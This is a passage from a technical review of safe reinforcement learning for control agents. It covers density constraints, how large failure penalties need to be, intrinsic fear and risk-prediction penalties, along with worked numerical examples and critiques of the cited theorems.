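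1. Train a policy on the adjusted reward with any standard algorithm.
2. Run the policy and estimate the density of every state.
3. Update the multipliers with a step size $\alpha$:
$$\sigma_+\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \sigma_++\alpha(\rho^\pi-\rho_{\max})\big),\qquad \sigma_-\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \sigma_-+\alpha(\rho_{\min}-\rho^\pi)\big).$$
4. Stop if every density is within its bounds and every multiplier is zero unless the density is exactly at the corresponding bound.

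The first policy ignores the bounds because all the penalties are still zero. Qin and colleagues saw occasional violations early in training and acknowledge that the algorithm does not prevent them.

A test with delivery vans shows that the update can handle many bounds. The vans had to visit each of up to 100 service points at a minimum frequency on the way to a shipping centre. The comparison method drew sets of multipliers at random and gradually concentrated on the best ones. With 10 points and a minimum density of 0.1, DCRL took 1.35 seconds and the random search took 164 seconds. With 100 points and a minimum density of 0.5, DCRL took 154 seconds, while the random search found no acceptable policy within its 600-second limit.

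### Counting visits in a continuous space

With finitely many states, estimating density is a matter of counting. In a batch of $N$ episodes, each visit at step $j$ adds $\gamma^j/N$ to the density of that state. In a continuous space, the agent almost never returns to exactly the same state, so $\rho(s)$ has to mean visits per unit of volume around $s$. Qin and colleagues use kernel density estimation, which spreads each visit over its neighbourhood:

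$$\hat\rho(s)=\sum_{k}\frac{\gamma^{t_k}}{N}\,K_h(s-x_k).$$

The sum runs over every visit $k$ in the batch, where $x_k$ is the visited state, $t_k$ is the episode step of that visit, and the kernel $K_h$ is a bump of width $h$ with total volume 1. The multipliers are also functions of a continuous state. DCRL updates them at a sample of states and interpolates linearly between those states.

The choice of kernel matters most for forbidden states. A Gaussian kernel is positive everywhere, so, as Chen and Ames point out, the estimated density of a danger area could never reach zero and their algorithm would never stop. They use the Epanechnikov kernel instead, which in one dimension is

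$$K_h(u)=\frac{3}{4h}\Big(1-\frac{u^2}{h^2}\Big)\ \text{ for } |u|\le h,\qquad K_h(u)=0\ \text{ otherwise.}$$

This kernel still blurs the boundary. Suppose $h$ is 50 centimetres and a robot comes within 40 centimetres of a forbidden strip once per episode. The estimated density at the edge of the strip is 0.54 visits per metre, although the robot never enters. With an upper bound of zero, the penalty would keep rising until the robot stayed at least 50 centimetres away. A smaller $h$ reduces this error but makes the estimate noisier, because fewer samples contribute to it at each point.

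Chen and Ames favour kernels in high-dimensional problems because the computing time grows with the number of simulated runs, not exponentially with the number of dimensions. But the number of runs needed for a precise estimate rises steeply with dimension. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) calls reliable estimation of the state-action density "the main bottleneck" in continuous spaces, and fits a model to the density by maximum likelihood. Lin, Magd and Vaswani (2026), in *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, assume that the transition probabilities have a simple structure in terms of known features. The agent can then estimate densities without listing every state, but someone has to supply suitable features.

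### What the convergence theorem covers

Qin and colleagues prove that DCRL converges to near the right multipliers even though each round of training produces an imperfect policy. They assume that the negative return is a strongly convex function of the densities (it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount $m$ everywhere), that the step size $\alpha$ is at most $m$, and that each policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best adjusted return for the current multipliers. The distance to an optimal set of multipliers is then at most proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon/m}$, and the error in the dual value is at most proportional to $\varepsilon/m^2$.

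Expected return is linear in the densities, so it never meets the first assumption by itself. Qin and colleagues suggest adding a term that supplies the curvature. In the hazard-zone example with an upper bound of 0.5, this term would also stop the robot from switching between always and never entering. If $x$ is the density of the zone, subtracting $0.05x^2$ from the return gives $m=0.1$. As the charge $\sigma$ rises from 0.9 to 1, the best density, $(1-\sigma)/0.1$, falls gradually from 1 to 0 instead of jumping. With a step size of 0.1, the charge rises by 0.05 per round and reaches 0.95 after 19 rounds. The robot then enters half the time and leaves after one step, so the density equals the bound and the charge stops changing. The extra term does not change the best policy here, but it can in other problems.

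The theorem gives no bound on how far the final densities might exceed their limits. At a charge of 0.95, a robot that enters with probability 0.64 loses only about 0.001 of the adjusted return, but its density is 28 per cent above the limit. The proof also assumes that each policy's density is known exactly, so it does not account for estimation error. Qin and colleagues promise in their summary that the constraints will be satisfied, which is true of an exact solution but does not follow for a trained agent.

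### Electric vehicles, motors and drones

The main experiment routes electric vehicles through Manhattan, on a map with 1,024 road nodes and 137 charging stations. Each vehicle starts at a random node, chooses a direction at every node and decides how long to charge at each station. It loses reward in proportion to the distance it travels and gains 10 when it reaches its goal. One set of limits caps the density of low-energy states, and another caps the density of vehicles at each station. These limits conflict because charging longer prevents low batteries but fills the stations.

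Qin and colleagues compared DCRL with three methods that limit expected cost: Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), projection-based CPO (PCPO) and reward constrained policy optimization (RCPO). PCPO first improves the policy while ignoring the constraint, then projects the result back onto the allowed set. RCPO is a Lagrangian method that subtracts a weighted cost from the reward. Each density estimate used 2,000 episodes, and the results are averages over 10 trials. All four methods met the energy limit. Among the 16 busiest stations, DCRL kept densities below their caps where the other methods exceeded them. DCRL also earned the highest reward.

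In the motor task, the agent had to make a motor follow a changing target speed while limiting the density of high temperatures. DCRL again had the highest reward within the limit. When the motor became too hot, the DCRL agent reduced the power even though the target speed was still high, then increased it after the motor cooled. The RCPO agent stopped increasing the power but didn't reduce it, so the motor stayed hot.

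The drone task used both lower and upper bounds. A drone sprayed pesticide at a constant rate over five regions of a field, so the amount each region received depended on how long the drone spent above it. DCRL treated the largest share of the field correctly and finished in the fewest steps.

Qin and colleagues also compared DCRL with other methods on five standard simulated robot tasks, including two from *Safety Gym*. DCRL generally earned more reward than the others while meeting the constraint, though on a task with a four-legged robot it trailed PCPO for the first 400 policy updates.

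### Did the baselines have a fair test?

For the density tasks, Qin and colleagues converted the density limits into thresholds on expected cost and gave these to the baselines. They do not state whether each charging station had its own cost and threshold. If the baselines received one combined cost, they could exceed the limit at one station by staying far enough below it at another. For example, if two stations each have a limit of 10, a policy with a density of 18 at one and 2 at the other meets a combined limit of 20. This policy would be counted as violating the density limits even though it satisfied the constraint the baseline was given.

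If each station had its own cost, RCPO with a separate multiplier for each cost would train on the same adjusted reward as DCRL. Any large difference between them would have to come from something else, such as tuning or how each method estimates visits. Qin and colleagues gave all methods the same number of network parameters, but they had to write their own version of RCPO because no official code was available.

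DCRL's advantage seems to depend at least partly on having many limits. On a simulated Mars rover with a single limit on time in a dangerous area, DCRL and RCPO both met the limit and used similar amounts of energy. On two other field layouts for the drone, RCPO controlled the pesticide about as well as DCRL but needed more time. The *Safety Gym* tasks started with ordinary cost limits, so DCRL's higher rewards there can't be due to a constraint that the other methods couldn't express.

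### Are density limits more expressive than cost limits?

When there are finitely many states, density bounds are a kind of limit on expected cost, although Qin and colleagues argue that density constraints are more general than such limits. An upper bound on a state's density limits the expected value of a cost that is 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, and a lower bound does the same with a cost of −1 in that state. A problem with density bounds is therefore a constrained Markov decision process with up to two limits for each state. These limits are linear in the state-action densities, and *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the allowed densities form a convex polytope, a region with flat sides, under any finite number of linear limits.

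Bounds on individual states cannot express every cost limit. Suppose two dangerous states share a limit of one expected visit in total. An upper bound of 1 on each state would allow two expected visits, while a bound of one half on each would forbid a policy that visits only the first state, once. Qin and colleagues describe cost limits as a special case of density constraints, but they use a weighted sum of densities, which their bounds on single states do not include.

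Their better argument is a practical one, that a cost-based method would need a separate value function for every state with a bound. This is a serious obstacle for CPO, which estimates the cost advantage for each limit and enforces all the limits within every update. A Lagrangian method avoids it by combining the reward and all the penalties into a single adjusted reward, which one value function can predict. DCRL is a Lagrangian method with a multiplier for each state, and it estimates all the densities from the same batch of episodes, so it can handle thousands of limits. The designer no longer has to invent a cost function, though someone still has to choose the bounds.

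### Work since 2021

There seems to be little direct follow-up from 2025 and 2026. The closest is *Situational-Constrained Sequential Resources Allocation via Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which limits weighted sums of densities over regions. These limits can express fairness, for instance by capping the difference between the supplies two districts receive. They can also form conditional rules, such as "if region 1 gets more than 2 units, region 2 must get at least 2".

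Conditional rules are harder to train for because the allowed densities no longer form a convex set. Suppose the rule is that if region 1 gets more than 2 units, region 2 must get at least 2. A policy that gives the two regions 4 and 2 units satisfies it, and so does one that gives them 1 and 0. Choosing between these policies with a coin toss gives averages of 2.5 and 1, which violates the rule. The proof that Lagrangian methods have no duality gap depends on such mixtures being allowed. Zhang and colleagues split the rule into two alternatives, "region 1 gets at most 2" or "region 2 gets at least 2", and penalise violations of one alternative at a time. They pick the alternative at random, favouring the one with the lower accumulated penalty. Always picking the one that looks closest to being satisfied could trap the agent if no policy can satisfy it.

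They tested the method in simulations of medical supplies in Beijing and pesticide on a farm in Saskatchewan, with 10 runs per task. On a medical task that required equal shares when supplies were inadequate, their method had no violations, while two versions of DCRL had average violations of 32 and 8. But each version of DCRL enforced only one of the two alternatives, adequate supplies or equal shares, and RCPO received a substitute cost, so these baselines were again trained on different constraints from the one tested. On a harder medical task that required both equal and adequate supplies, the new method's average violation was 37, compared with 54 for an agent with no constraints.

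Other recent papers use parts of the idea. Lin and colleagues list penalties for exceeding density limits as one use of their theory, but their experiments test exploration, imitation and reaching several targets. Multipliers that depend on the state also appear with other constraints. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires a safety condition to hold at every step, not just on average. In *BEE* (2026), which trains robots with human corrections, the multiplier stayed near zero in states where the policy already agreed with the corrections and was large where it did not, a difference that a single multiplier for all states would have averaged out.

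### Different behaviour with equal densities

Policies A and B in the hazard-zone example have the same density in every state before the goal, since both average one step in the zone per episode.

| Expected count per episode | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to the fork | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Visits to the zone | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Choices to enter | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Choices to take the bypass | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
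| Choices to leave the zone | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Choices to stay in the zone | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

Any bounds on the state densities at the fork and the zone therefore allow both A and B or forbid both. The state density adds together the counts of all actions taken in a state, which hides the difference between A and B. The state-action density keeps a separate count for each action, which is why *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) can recover a policy from it.

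A density limit can distinguish the two policies if the designer adds to the state the number of steps the robot has already spent in the zone. The density of "twenty-first step in the zone" is then the probability that a stay lasts at least that long, which is 0 under policy A and $0.1\times0.9^{20}\approx0.012$ under policy B. An upper bound of 0.01 on this density allows A and rules out B. Density limits can therefore restrict rare long stays that don't show up in an average, but the agent has to estimate the densities of many more states, most of which it seldom visits.

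Density is also an average over episodes and a sum over time, so limiting it only weakly protects against crowding. Suppose 2,000 vehicles each have a 1 per cent chance, independently of one another, of using a station in the same hour. The expected number is 20, but more than 20 will arrive about 44 per cent of the time, so a station with 20 places would often be full even if the policy met a density limit of 20. Limits at each time step, as in the 2016 work on groups of agents, at least stop a quiet hour from offsetting a busy one. For some purposes only the end of the episode matters, and *Online Markov Decision Processes with Terminal Law Constraints* (2026) restricts the distribution of states at that point.

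### When the count is zero

Setting an upper bound of zero on a state's density is the natural way to forbid a catastrophe, but an agent can't confirm from samples that it meets the bound. Suppose it never enters the forbidden state in 2,000 episodes, the number used for each density estimate in the vehicle experiment. If its true probability of entering is $p$ per episode, the chance of seeing no entries is $(1-p)^{2000}$, which is 5 per cent at $p\approx0.0015$. At 95 per cent confidence, the result is compatible with an entry probability of up to about 0.15 per cent. At that upper limit, a fleet that makes 10,000 trips a day would enter the forbidden state about 15 times a day.

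The corresponding bound on the density is looser, because an agent that enters an undesirable state may stay there. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps, an entry probability of 0.15 per cent is compatible with a density of up to 1.5. Kernel smoothing cannot make up for the missing evidence. With the Epanechnikov kernel, an estimate of zero means only that no sampled state was within the kernel's width of the point being estimated. With a Gaussian kernel, the estimate is positive whether or not the agent ever entered.

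## How large must a penalty for failure be?

The simplest way to forbid a state altogether is to keep a single reward and subtract a fixed amount $K$ whenever the agent enters the unsafe set. This requires no density limits or adjustable multipliers, and any standard algorithm can then train the policy. Research on self-driving cars often uses this method, and *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a hand-set collision penalty as one of two general approaches. Other researchers make the penalty grow with the damage or the speed of the collision.

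In the hazard-zone example, the robot takes the bypass whenever the penalty for entering the zone is above 1, so a penalty of 1.01 works as well as a penalty of a million. A realistic task may have no such threshold, and if it has one, the designer rarely knows its value.

### Failing on purpose

If the penalty is too small, failure can be the best plan. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) show this with a chain of four states. From the start state, one action leads to an unsafe state, where the episode ends. The other leads to an intermediate state, from which one more step reaches the goal. Every step carries a penalty of 1, including the step into the unsafe state. The total penalty is therefore 1 for failing and 2 for reaching the goal, so the agent does better by failing. It heads for the goal only if the penalty for entering the unsafe state is more than 2.

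Random outcomes raise this threshold. Suppose that an action at the start has the opposite effect with probability $q < 1/2$, and that the last step to the goal fails with the same probability and must then be retried. The long route then has an expected cost of $1+1/(1-q)$, which is 2.67 at $q=0.4$. The penalty must exceed this cost, or the agent will prefer the unsafe state to repeated attempts at the last step.

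In a deterministic world, one can read the penalty as the longest detour the agent will take to avoid failure. *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Leahy, Mann and Serlin, 2023) sets the penalty for a bad region at a multiple of the penalty for an ordinary step. If the step penalty is 0.1 and the multiple is 50, the agent will walk up to 50 extra steps to stay out of the region.

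### Why a finite penalty can be enough

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, prove that a sufficient penalty exists under these conditions:

- The environment is deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result.
- Rewards are bounded, and the agent discounts them.
- Entering the unsafe set ends the episode.
- Every episode starts in the feasible set, from which some policy can avoid failure forever.
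- There is a number $T$ such that an agent outside the feasible set fails within $T$ steps, whatever it does.

There is then a finite penalty $K^*$ above which every optimal policy avoids the unsafe set and earns the highest return of all policies that do.

The proof compares the two sides of the boundary of the feasible set. Outside it, the agent can collect rewards for at most $T$ steps before it pays the penalty. If $r_{\max}\ge 0$ is the highest reward available there, the value of any such state is at most

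$$r_{\max}\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma}-\gamma^{T}K.$$

Raising $K$ lowers this bound without limit. Inside the feasible set, the best safe policy never incurs the penalty, so the value of a state cannot fall below a fixed amount. Once $K$ is large enough, leaving the set is worse than staying, even if the step that leaves it earns the highest possible reward, so an optimal policy never leaves. Since it incurs no penalty, its penalised return equals its ordinary return, and no other safe policy can do better. Raising $K$ further lowers only the values of states outside the set, which the policy never visits.

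This result covers a limit of zero, which the duality theorem of Paternain and colleagues does not. It does not extend to positive limits, where a fixed penalty, like a fixed Lagrange multiplier, can leave the best allowed policy tied with others. In an example by Massiani and colleagues, the best allowed policy takes an unsafe action with probability 0.1. Only one penalty makes that policy optimal, and at that penalty every other probability scores equally well.

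### What makes the threshold high

The threshold $K^*$ depends on how long failure takes. Massiani and colleagues describe a robot on a shelf that receives a reward of −1 per unit of time until it reaches the safe far end. If it drives off the near edge, it receives +1 per unit of time while it falls, then breaks. If the shelf takes 5 units of time to cross and a reward one unit of time away counts for 37 per cent of its value, their formula gives a threshold of about 4.4 for a fall lasting 1 unit and about 295 for a fall lasting 5. The penalty comes only at the end of the fall, and by then discounting has removed most of its effect.

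A robot that discounts future rewards more heavily also needs a larger penalty. If it discounts five times as fast, the threshold for the short fall rises from 4.4 to 59. However, the threshold is not at its lowest without discounting. In that case, the trip to the safe end has a total reward of −5 and the fall has a reward of 1, so the penalty has to exceed 6. Massiani and colleagues conclude that if one doomed state leads to another, it is better to penalise the earlier one.

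The penalty needed also depends on the ordinary reward. In a second example, a satellite must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. If it earns a reward only at its target orbit, any positive penalty is enough. A reward of 1 for being near the right altitude, whatever the satellite's speed, raises the threshold to 111, because the satellite can collect this reward while moving too fast to avoid failure. A reward function that subtracts reward for high speed and fuel use has a threshold of 136, because it makes some safe states unattractive.

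### A bound from the time to failure

The formula for $K^*$ requires the lowest value of any feasible state, which a designer rarely knows. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) derives a bound from simpler quantities. It assumes that an agent that enters the unsafe set stays there forever and receives $-C$ at every step. The environment is again deterministic, and a doomed state must lead to failure within $H$ steps. For a car heading towards a pedestrian, $H$ is at most the number of steps needed to brake to a standstill.

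At best, an agent that takes a doomed action receives $r_{\max}$ for $H$ steps and $-C$ from then on. At worst, an agent that stays safe receives $r_{\min}$ forever. Discounting gives the first $H$ steps a share $1-\gamma^H$ of the total weight and all later steps a share $\gamma^H$. The safe action is therefore better whenever

$$r_{\min}>(1-\gamma^H)\,r_{\max}-\gamma^H C,
\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad
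C>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}}-r_{\max}.$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, the bound gives the following values. The last column lists the sum of the discounted charges, which is the equivalent single penalty at the moment of failure.

| Steps to failure, $H$ | $C$ must exceed | Equivalent single penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 11 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 173 |
| 500 | 151 | 15,120 |

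The penalty per step can be much smaller than the ordinary rewards when failure comes quickly, but it has to be enormous when failure comes slowly. The bound also depends on an accurate estimate of $H$. Suppose the designer assumes 10 steps and sets $C$ at 0.11, but the agent can enter a state from which it earns 1 per step and fails after 100 steps. The agent would then choose that state over any safe plan that earns less than about 0.6 per step forever.

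Thomas and colleagues build the bound into an algorithm that learns to predict the environment and trains partly on imagined 10-step runs. The algorithm recalculates $C$ from the rewards seen so far. Their safety theorem assumes the agent plans for the worst of several predicted outcomes, one of which is always correct. In practice, they average over the predictions because planning for the worst seemed to discourage exploration too much.

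Thomas and colleagues tested the algorithm on four simulated walking and running robots, with five runs for each method. Failure meant falling over or, for one robot, touching the ground with its head. The algorithm earned similar or higher returns than several methods that do not predict the environment, with a fraction of their failures during training. When they fixed the penalty $C$ by hand, larger values reduced failures further but made reward grow more slowly.

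### When outcomes are random

If failure is a matter of chance, an agent facing a finite penalty $K$ accepts an extra failure probability $q$ whenever the reward it gains exceeds $qK$. For example, *Enhance Sample Efficiency and Robustness of End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving* (2022) uses a collision penalty of 200 and a reward per step equal to the car's speed in metres per second. The expected penalty for a 1-in-1,000 risk of collision is then 0.2, while a car travelling at 8 metres per second receives 40 times that in a single step.

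Penalties for failure are often far too small. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) calculated the crash risk at which published reward functions make driving and not driving equally good. Even under the most risk-averse of them, the two are equally good when the car crashes about 2,000 times as often as the paper's estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. The researchers who designed the reward functions did not intend this. They had chosen penalties that looked large next to the other rewards, without working out what crash risk they implied.

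A larger penalty lowers the risk that the robot accepts, but the penalty needed to change its behavior can be very large. Suppose that crossing the hazard zone destroys the robot once in 1,000 episodes and the bypass destroys it once in 1,100. Crossing earns 1 more than the bypass, so the robot takes the bypass only if the penalty exceeds 11,000. Above that threshold, the robot gives up half its return to avoid one loss in 11,000 episodes, which the designer may also not want. A penalty above the threshold has no such side effect in a deterministic world.

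If the agent can vary its risk continuously, there may be no finite penalty large enough to eliminate the risk of failure. For example, a robot might earn $v$ for moving at speed $v$ and crash with probability $0.01v^2$. If the penalty for crashing is $K$, its best speed is $50/K$, so some risk remains at every finite penalty. At a penalty of 100 it moves at speed 0.5 and crashes in 0.25 per cent of episodes, and at 1,000 it moves at speed 0.05 and crashes in 0.0025 per cent.

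An infinite penalty does not help when every policy has some chance of failure. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (2012) points out that every policy then has an infinite expected cost, so the agent cannot tell a careful policy from a reckless one. Massiani and colleagues expect their theorem to hold under random disturbances if some policy can avoid failure whatever the disturbance. If no policy can, they expect penalties to harm performance, and they recommend a limit on risk.

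Thomas and colleagues also sketch an extension to random outcomes, but it does not work as written. They call an action irrecoverable if the probability of eventual failure is at least $p$ under every policy, and assume that such an action leads to failure within $H$ steps with probability at least $q$. Their bound on $C$ is valid only if $q\gamma^H>p$. But they also note that $q$ cannot exceed $p$, so the condition never holds with discounting.

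### Policies that act at random

Randomness in the policy itself causes a similar problem. Soft actor-critic, a widely used training algorithm, adds a bonus for unpredictable behaviour, weighted by a temperature. An optimal policy then gives every action, including fatal ones, a positive probability. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) prove in *Viability of Future Actions* that no finite penalty removes this risk, but a large enough one makes the probability of each fatal action as small as the designer likes.

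In the hazard-zone example, if the entry penalty is 2 and the robot always leaves after one step, the bypass earns 1 and crossing earns 0. The robot still enters with probability 0.7 per cent at a temperature of 0.2 and 27 per cent at a temperature of 1, so the penalty has to grow with the temperature to keep entry rare. The guarantee of Thomas and colleagues has the same gap in practice, because their algorithm builds on soft actor-critic.

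The remedy is to stop sampling after training and always take the most probable action. If the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, the resulting policy is safe in a deterministic environment. A higher temperature during training can even help if the penalty is high enough. Fewer actions are safe near a cliff, so an agent that earns a bonus for keeping more actions available stays away from the edge. In tests on a pendulum and a hopping robot, policies trained at higher temperatures withstood stronger random disturbances to their actions. These policies also performed worse on the task, and some hopping robots learned to stand still.

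### The harm done by huge penalties

An enormous penalty can stop the agent from learning its task, although in theory it would spare the designer from having to know the threshold. An untrained agent fails often, so if each failure is heavily penalized, it may learn to avoid all movement and never learn that it could move safely. In the 2022 driving paper, the car tended to wait for the episode to end if the penalty for leaving the lane was excessive. Knox and colleagues likewise warn that large collision penalties can produce a car that does not drive.

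Huge penalties also make values hard to estimate. In *Closing the Planning-Learning Loop with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2021), a collision at the top speed of 6 metres per second carries a penalty of 36,500, while the penalty for driving slowly is at most 4 per step. An error of one percentage point in the estimated chance of such a collision changes the estimated value of a state by 365, as much as the penalty for standing still for about 90 steps. The paper therefore trains one value function for collisions and another for everything else, and adds the two.

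The theorem of Massiani and colleagues concerns exact values, so it does not cover these difficulties. A neural network uses the same parameters for states on both sides of the feasible set's boundary, so a very low value on one side can distort its estimates on the other. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety for a trained network, and suggest using the smallest sufficient penalty.

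### Estimating the smallest sufficient penalty

Nangue Tasse and colleagues try to find that penalty automatically. They define a safe policy as one with the lowest possible probability of failure, which makes sense even if some risk is unavoidable. Their formula for the penalty, which they call the Minmax penalty, is

$$K=(r_{\max}-r_{\min})\,\frac{D}{\kappa},$$

or $-r_{\min}$ if that is larger. The diameter $D$ is the longest expected time to the end of an episode, over all starting states and all policies sure to reach an end. The controllability $\kappa$ is the smallest difference that a change of policy makes to the probability of ending safely, measured from the starting state where the difference is greatest. The numerator limits how much reward a risky policy can gain, and $\kappa$ is the least extra risk it can take, so their ratio is a price at which no risk is worthwhile.

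Nangue Tasse and colleagues call this penalty exact and claim that any smaller one leads to unsafe behaviour, but their four-state chain is a counterexample. With $q=0.4$, the diameter is 2 and the controllability $\kappa$ is 0.2, so the formula gives 10, although any penalty above 2.67 is enough. The definition of controllability is also too strict. If two routes to the goal are equally safe, as in most mazes, $\kappa$ is zero and the formula gives no finite penalty. The definition presumably has to ignore pairs of policies with the same risk.

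An agent cannot easily measure $D$ or $\kappa$, so the practical algorithm instead records the highest and lowest state values the agent has estimated so far and sets the penalty to the difference between them. This treats $\kappa$ as 1, the value Nangue Tasse and colleagues assign to deterministic environments. Whenever the agent enters an unsafe state, it receives this penalty in place of the usual reward. The records never reset, so the penalty can only grow. This protects against a penalty that starts too small, but it also makes an early overestimate permanent.

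The first test of the method used a small grid with a lava cell, where a random action replaced the agent's choice a quarter of the time. Small fixed penalties led to unsafe policies and large ones lengthened training, while the learned penalty kept failures low without slowing training much. The learned penalty was larger when random actions were more frequent.

The harder test was a *Safety Gym* navigation task, modified so that any collision ended the episode with a reward of −1. Over 10 runs, agents trained with the learned penalty failed far less often than agents trained with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), with a Lagrangian method or with no safety mechanism. The other three earned higher returns but kept colliding, even though CPO and the Lagrangian method had a cost limit of zero. A limit of zero is awkward for a Lagrangian method because the cost can never fall below it,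 so the multiplier can only rise, but Nangue Tasse and colleagues report that it was the best limit they found for both methods.

Their approach applies only where failure ends the episode, and it gives every failure the same penalty. A household robot trained this way would avoid breaking a vase as strictly as it avoids hitting a child.

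## Does penalising closeness to undesirable states keep an agent away from them?

A penalty for failure arrives only when the agent fails, and by then failure may have been unavoidable for many steps. Massiani and colleagues therefore recommend penalising earlier states from which failure is already unavoidable. Other methods penalise states near the unsafe set, so that the agent loses reward while it can still avoid failure. Whether this works depends on how nearness is measured, which can be by physical distance, the number of steps before failure, or the predicted probability of failure.

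### Why physical distance misleads

A car travelling at 20 metres per second (m/s) that can brake at 5 m/s² needs $20^2/(2\times 5)=40$ metres to stop. If it is 30 metres from a wall, it will hit the wall at 10 m/s even with full braking. A parked car 5 metres from the wall is safe. If both cars can also accelerate at 5 m/s², the measures of closeness compare as follows.

| | Moving at 20 m/s, 30 m away | Parked, 5 m away |
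|---|---|---|
| Distance to the wall | 30 m | 5 m |
| Time to a crash with full acceleration | 1.3 s | 1.4 s |
| Time to a crash with full braking | 2 s | no crash |
| Probability of a crash with a careful driver | 1 | 0 |

Distance rates the safer car as the more dangerous one. The shortest possible time to a crash is nearly the same for both cars, because it measures how quickly a driver could crash on purpose. The time to a crash under full braking does distinguish them. The probability of a crash does too, but it depends on the driver. If the driver always accelerates, the probability is 1 for both cars.

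A distance penalty can also distort the task. If a delivery robot's charger stands beside a staircase, the robot loses reward for every minute it charges, although it is in no danger there. In the hazard-zone example with a penalty of 1.1 per step in the zone, the bypass earns 1 and a quick crossing earns 0.9. Suppose the designer also subtracts 0.1 for each step at the edge of the zone. If the bypass follows the edge for four steps and a crossing spends two steps there, the bypass earns 0.6 and the crossing earns 0.7, so the added penalty leads the robot to cross the zone.

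### Intrinsic fear

Intrinsic fear measures closeness in steps. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) proposes it for deep Q-networks (DQNs), which estimate action values with a neural network and learn from a store of past experience. Once such an agent avoids catastrophes, examples of them become rare in the store or disappear. Further training can then change the network's estimates until the agent repeats the old mistake. A large negative reward for failure does not prevent this, because the reward is recorded with the failure and disappears from the store with it.

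Their method adds a second network that learns to recognise danger:

1. When a catastrophe happens, the agent copies the last $k$ states before it into a danger buffer. The number $k$ is the fear radius.
2. The agent copies earlier states into a safe buffer.
3. A classifier trains on equal numbers of states from the two buffers and learns to output a danger score $F(s)$ between 0 and 1.
4. The agent subtracts the score of the next state, multiplied by a fear factor $\lambda$, from the target towards which it adjusts its action values:

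$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-\lambda F(s').$$

The danger buffer keeps its entries throughout training, so the classifier continues to learn from old catastrophes. The fear factor rises gradually from zero, which Lipton and colleagues found more stable.

$F(s)$ is described as the probability of a catastrophe within $k$ steps, but drawing equally from the two buffers inflates it. If 1 per cent of visited states precede a catastrophe, a state that leads to one only 1 per cent of the time gets a score of 0.5. The permanent buffer may also hold outdated examples, because a state where an early, poor policy crashed stays in it even if the current policy could pass through safely.

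Lipton and colleagues' main theorem limits how much reward an agent loses because of the fear penalty, but it does not limit the number of catastrophes. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy is in a danger state with probability at most $\epsilon$, an agent that optimises the penalised reward perfectly loses at most $\lambda\epsilon$ in average reward, where $\lambda$ is the fear factor. One experiment used a fear factor of 40, for which the bound is informative only if $\epsilon$ is below 2.5 per cent.

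A second theorem covers classifier errors. It bounds the lost reward by a quantity that shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of training samples. In the proof, this quantity includes the product of the fear factor, the VC dimension (a measure of the classifier's complexity) and a constant of 3,200. With a fear factor of 40 and a VC dimension of 1,000, $N$ must exceed 128 million before the bound drops below 1, the largest possible loss of ordinary reward.

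The experiments give better evidence for the method. In Adventure Seeker, a player on a hill earns more reward the higher it stands but dies if it goes over the edge. An ordinary DQN quickly learned to avoid the edge, then drifted into always moving uphill. With a fear radius of 5, every agent trained with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 runs. Lipton and colleagues also showed the network past catastrophes more often, without a danger zone, and found no improvement over the ordinary DQN.

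In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, a short fear radius worked on some runs and failed on others. On the failed runs, the classifier gave a positive score only in the last five moves before a catastrophe, when it was too late to keep the pole up. Lipton and colleagues used a radius of 20 instead.

In the car example, one radius may not suit every state. At 20 m/s, a doomed car that brakes fully can take almost 4 seconds to reach the wall, or 40 steps at ten steps per second. At 5 m/s, it takes at most 1 second, or 10 steps. A radius of 10 steps would miss many doomed states at high speed, while a radius of 40 would penalise many harmless ones at low speed.

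Lipton and colleagues tested intrinsic fear on three Atari games, counting every lost life as a catastrophe, and it increased the score on all three. It also reduced deaths on Asteroids, but the death rate on Seaquest stayed about the same. They suggest that the Seaquest agent may have been accepting deaths in exchange for points. The penalty permits that exchange because it only reduces the agent's reward and, unlike a constraint, doesn't set a limit on deaths.

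### Predicting risk for each action

Zhang and Guo (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, estimate the probability that a particular action in a particular state will lead to failure. An ordinary classifier would need examples of safe actions, but an action that has not yet led to failure may still do so later. Their classifier therefore compares state-action pairs from unsafe episodes with pairs from all episodes. If $F$ is its output, Bayes' theorem gives the risk as

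$$p(\text{unsafe}\mid s,a)=\frac{F}{1-F}.$$

$F$ is capped at 0.5, which corresponds to a risk of 1. An output of one third corresponds to a risk of one half.

The agent loses $\lambda$ times the predicted risk at every step. Training also stops an episode early when the risk exceeds a threshold $\eta$, which Zhang and Guo set to 0.9. They derive a value of $\lambda$ that makes every unsafe episode worse than every safe one of the same length $H$:

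$$\lambda>\frac{(1-\gamma^H)(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{\eta\,\gamma^T(1-\gamma^{H-T})},$$

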